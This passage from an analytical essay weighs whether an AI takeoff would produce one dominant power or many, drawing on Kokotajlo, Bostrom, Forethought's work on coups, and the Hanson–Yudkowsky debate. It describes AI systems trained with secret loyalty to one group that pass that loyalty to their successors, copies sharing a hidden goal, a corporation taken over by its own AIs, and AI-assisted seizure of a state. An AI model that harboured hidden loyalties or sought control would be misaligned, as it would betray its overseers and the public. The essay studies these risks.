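He compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The leader gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

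To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose projects published 100 useful ideas a year at the old pace. A thirty-year lead would then mean 3,000 hoarded ideas, as would a three-year lead at ten times the pace or a 0.3-year lead at a hundred times the pace. But a project that is three years ahead before the takeoff has hoarded only 300. The table shows how long it would need to hoard the other 2,700 if nothing leaked and its rivals hoarded nothing.

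| Pace of progress | If 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own | If 30% are its own |
|---|---|---|
| The old pace | 243 years | 63 years |
| 10 times as fast | 24 years | 6 years |
| 100 times as fast | 2.4 years | 8 months |

Each row is a sped-up version of the one above. If leaks sped up by the same factor, a project in a fast takeoff would have no better chance of a decisive advantage than a country had in the Industrial Revolution. The corrected argument therefore depends even more than the original on the claim that leaks won't speed up.

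Kokotajlo accepted that his original argument had failed. The more widely a takeoff is distributed, the harder it is for one project to keep its lead, because most progress comes from elsewhere. He still believed that a project would probably get a decisive advantage if it could keep a lead of 0.3 to 3 years. He thought the same of a corporation that had 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the table, that works at a hundred times the old pace, but at ten times it takes about six years.

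No company clearly has such a share today, though OpenAI came close at the end of 2025 when measured by compute among only the five large American developers. Compute is only a rough measure of research, and a company's share could rise quickly if it were the first to automate its research.

The actor's initial size also matters. One reader of the 2019 essay pointed out that the thirty-year figure came from the largest countries, which were already a substantial part of the world economy. An AI project that spends $1 billion a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of that economy and would have to double nearly seventeen times to match it. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he didn't think the same of a company.

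Kokotajlo answered in his review that small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictured a corporation, usually one already taken over by its own AIs, gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war.

### Seizing a state

Forethought's 2025 work on AI-enabled coups examines how a small group might do this. People who try to seize power normally need many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. The research identifies three dangers:

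- **Open loyalty to a leader:** a head of state replaces people in the army and government with AI systems that obey him personally.
- **Secret loyalty:** somebody trains AI systems to serve one person or group while they appear to work normally, and these systems help pass the loyalty on to their successors.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons development or cyberattacks.

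Only the last of these requires a large lead over other AI projects. A president could replace officials with obedient AIs even if fifty companies sold equally good ones. So an AI-enabled coup can happen in a global takeoff, and it doesn't have to change any country's share of world output.

A coup in one country doesn't by itself make the world unipolar. If ten countries are equally strong and a dictator seizes one, there are still ten powers. For the coup to produce a singleton, that country must already be dominant or later become so, or the same group must take control of the others. Taking control of the others could be easier if many countries used one company's models. If ten armies relied on the same model, and it was secretly loyal to one person or group, that person or group might gain control of all ten, even though their countries had grown at the same rate.

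The appeals court in the Anthropic case accepted a mild version of this concern. The majority agreed with the government that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army's dependence on software that somebody else can change is a reason to worry even if Anthropic isn't planning a coup.

### Treaties and mergers

Several powers could also become one by agreement. Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious steps towards world government so far, both grew out of world wars. He thought another catastrophe could increase support for a singleton, as could growing problems that separate states could not solve.

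The Baruch Plan of 1946 was a limited attempt at this. The United States proposed that an international body control nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union refused because it expected to be outvoted in the United Nations, where communist countries were in the minority. A similar plan for AI would face the same problem, because a country that expects to lose every vote gives up much more by joining than one that expects to win.

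AI systems might merge more easily than governments do. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how many agents might hold power after a takeoff, describes two AIs that could fight over their resources. If the weaker one has 30% of the total, the stronger could change its own goals so that it spends up to 30% of the combined resources on the weaker one's goals. Both could then do better than in a war that destroyed some of the resources. The weaker AI would need to verify that the stronger had changed its goals and couldn't change them back.

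A bloc might combine an offer with a threat. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about using "robust military superiority" alongside a promise to share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support a democratic coalition. If nearly every country accepted, the world might become unipolar without conquest, though it would matter a great deal whether the coalition had one government or many.

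A single power could also emerge after the takeoff. Bostrom considered a second transition, in which several powers survive the arrival of superintelligence and a later technology gives one of them a decisive advantage. A multipolar outcome right after the takeoff may therefore be temporary.

### "Total Tech Wars" and "Singletons Rule OK"

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about winner-take-all technology in late November 2008. In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson wrote that people can treat any new technology as a war, since it always benefits some more than others. He thought a total war exists whenever a substantial group believes it does. If one side expects the other to accept only total victory, it stops cooperating and puts everything into winning, which gives the other side reason to do the same. Hanson wanted firms developing new technologies to seek profits and let themselves depend on one another.

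Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Singletons Rule OK*. He called a technology winner-take-all if it tends to give one local actor the option of becoming a singleton. He argued that this depends on the technology, not on anyone's attitude. An actor with that option might not take it, and might not harm anyone if it did.

In the comments on Hanson's post, he had described three possible "landscapes":

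- **Smooth:** nobody can take everything, even if participants don't share their technology.
- **Steep:** one participant will come to dominate if they don't share, but not if they do.
- **Cliffs:** even after they have shared everything, one more discovery gives somebody the option of taking over.

Yudkowsky argued that Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy could happen only in a steep landscape. He thought nanotechnology probably had such a landscape, but that AI's had cliffs. A cliff is one way a global takeoff could have a unipolar outcome, since ten companies could share their work and stay level for years until one made the decisive discovery.

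Hanson wanted to hear why AI would be so different from every earlier technology. He also worried about people acting on the belief that it would be. If an AI project announced that it planned to take over the world, others might attack it, even if its AI could never succeed. MAIM depends on the same reaction, but its supporters hope the threat of attack will stop such projects before anyone has to carry it out.

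So far, AI progress has looked more like a fast climb than a sudden jump. DeepSeek matched o1 within months, and two companies released proofs of the same famous conjecture on the same day. But these cases can't rule out a sudden jump at a capability level nobody has reached.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about singletons. Yudkowsky found a future without one "obviously abhorrent", because independent powers would waste enormous resources defending themselves and nobody could stop the worst of them from torturing minds on their own computers. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, he wanted emulations to set up a constitution for everyone, perhaps under majority control, which would create a singleton without a local takeoff. Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he feared that creating one might require a war.

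One reader preferred rival powers and "lots of incidental casualties" to any singleton he could imagine, because he expected a tyrant to eventually seize control of it. Yudkowsky answered that a well-designed AI need not be corruptible the way people are. Another reader thought moral uncertainty favoured a singleton, because a singleton can dissolve itself, while nobody can call back self-copying colonists once they have left.

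### Counting the powers

It isn't always clear how many powers there are. Suppose a company runs ten million copies of one AI model. If they all obey the company, they belong to one power. If each obeys a different customer, they may belong to ten million powers. And if training has given them all a shared hidden goal of their own, they may be a single power that nobody knows about.

Grace distinguishes an AI's capability from its strategic advantage. The copies of one AI could together be far more capable than humanity, yet the AI might have no decisive strategic advantage if different people control different copies.

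*Paths to singleton* treats agents with the same goals as one agent because it assumes they would coordinate well. But copies with identical code can have conflicting goals, for example if each tries to make its own owner as rich as possible.

The number of superintelligences also affects which outcome is safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. With a single superintelligence, the chance of a good outcome is 10%. With a large population, about 10% would share human values, and people might survive by joining a coalition with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome, though long wars between AIs could reverse that judgement. Their argument depends on the AIs' values being fairly independent. If every country used copies of the same model, the copies would probably all share human values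 or all lack them.

Agreements make counting even harder. Bostrom allows a singleton to contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A singleton could even be a moral code that spreads everywhere and that its followers enforce on everyone else. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the world is already a singleton if the term is that broad.

Bostrom defines a singleton more narrowly. It must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its domain, including taxation and who holds which territory. Today's international law can't do either. Ten powers that signed an AI treaty would remain separate as long as any of them could leave and defend itself. If they gave a joint body enough chips and weapons to stop them from leaving, they would form a singleton, even if each kept its own government,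 laws and AI companies.
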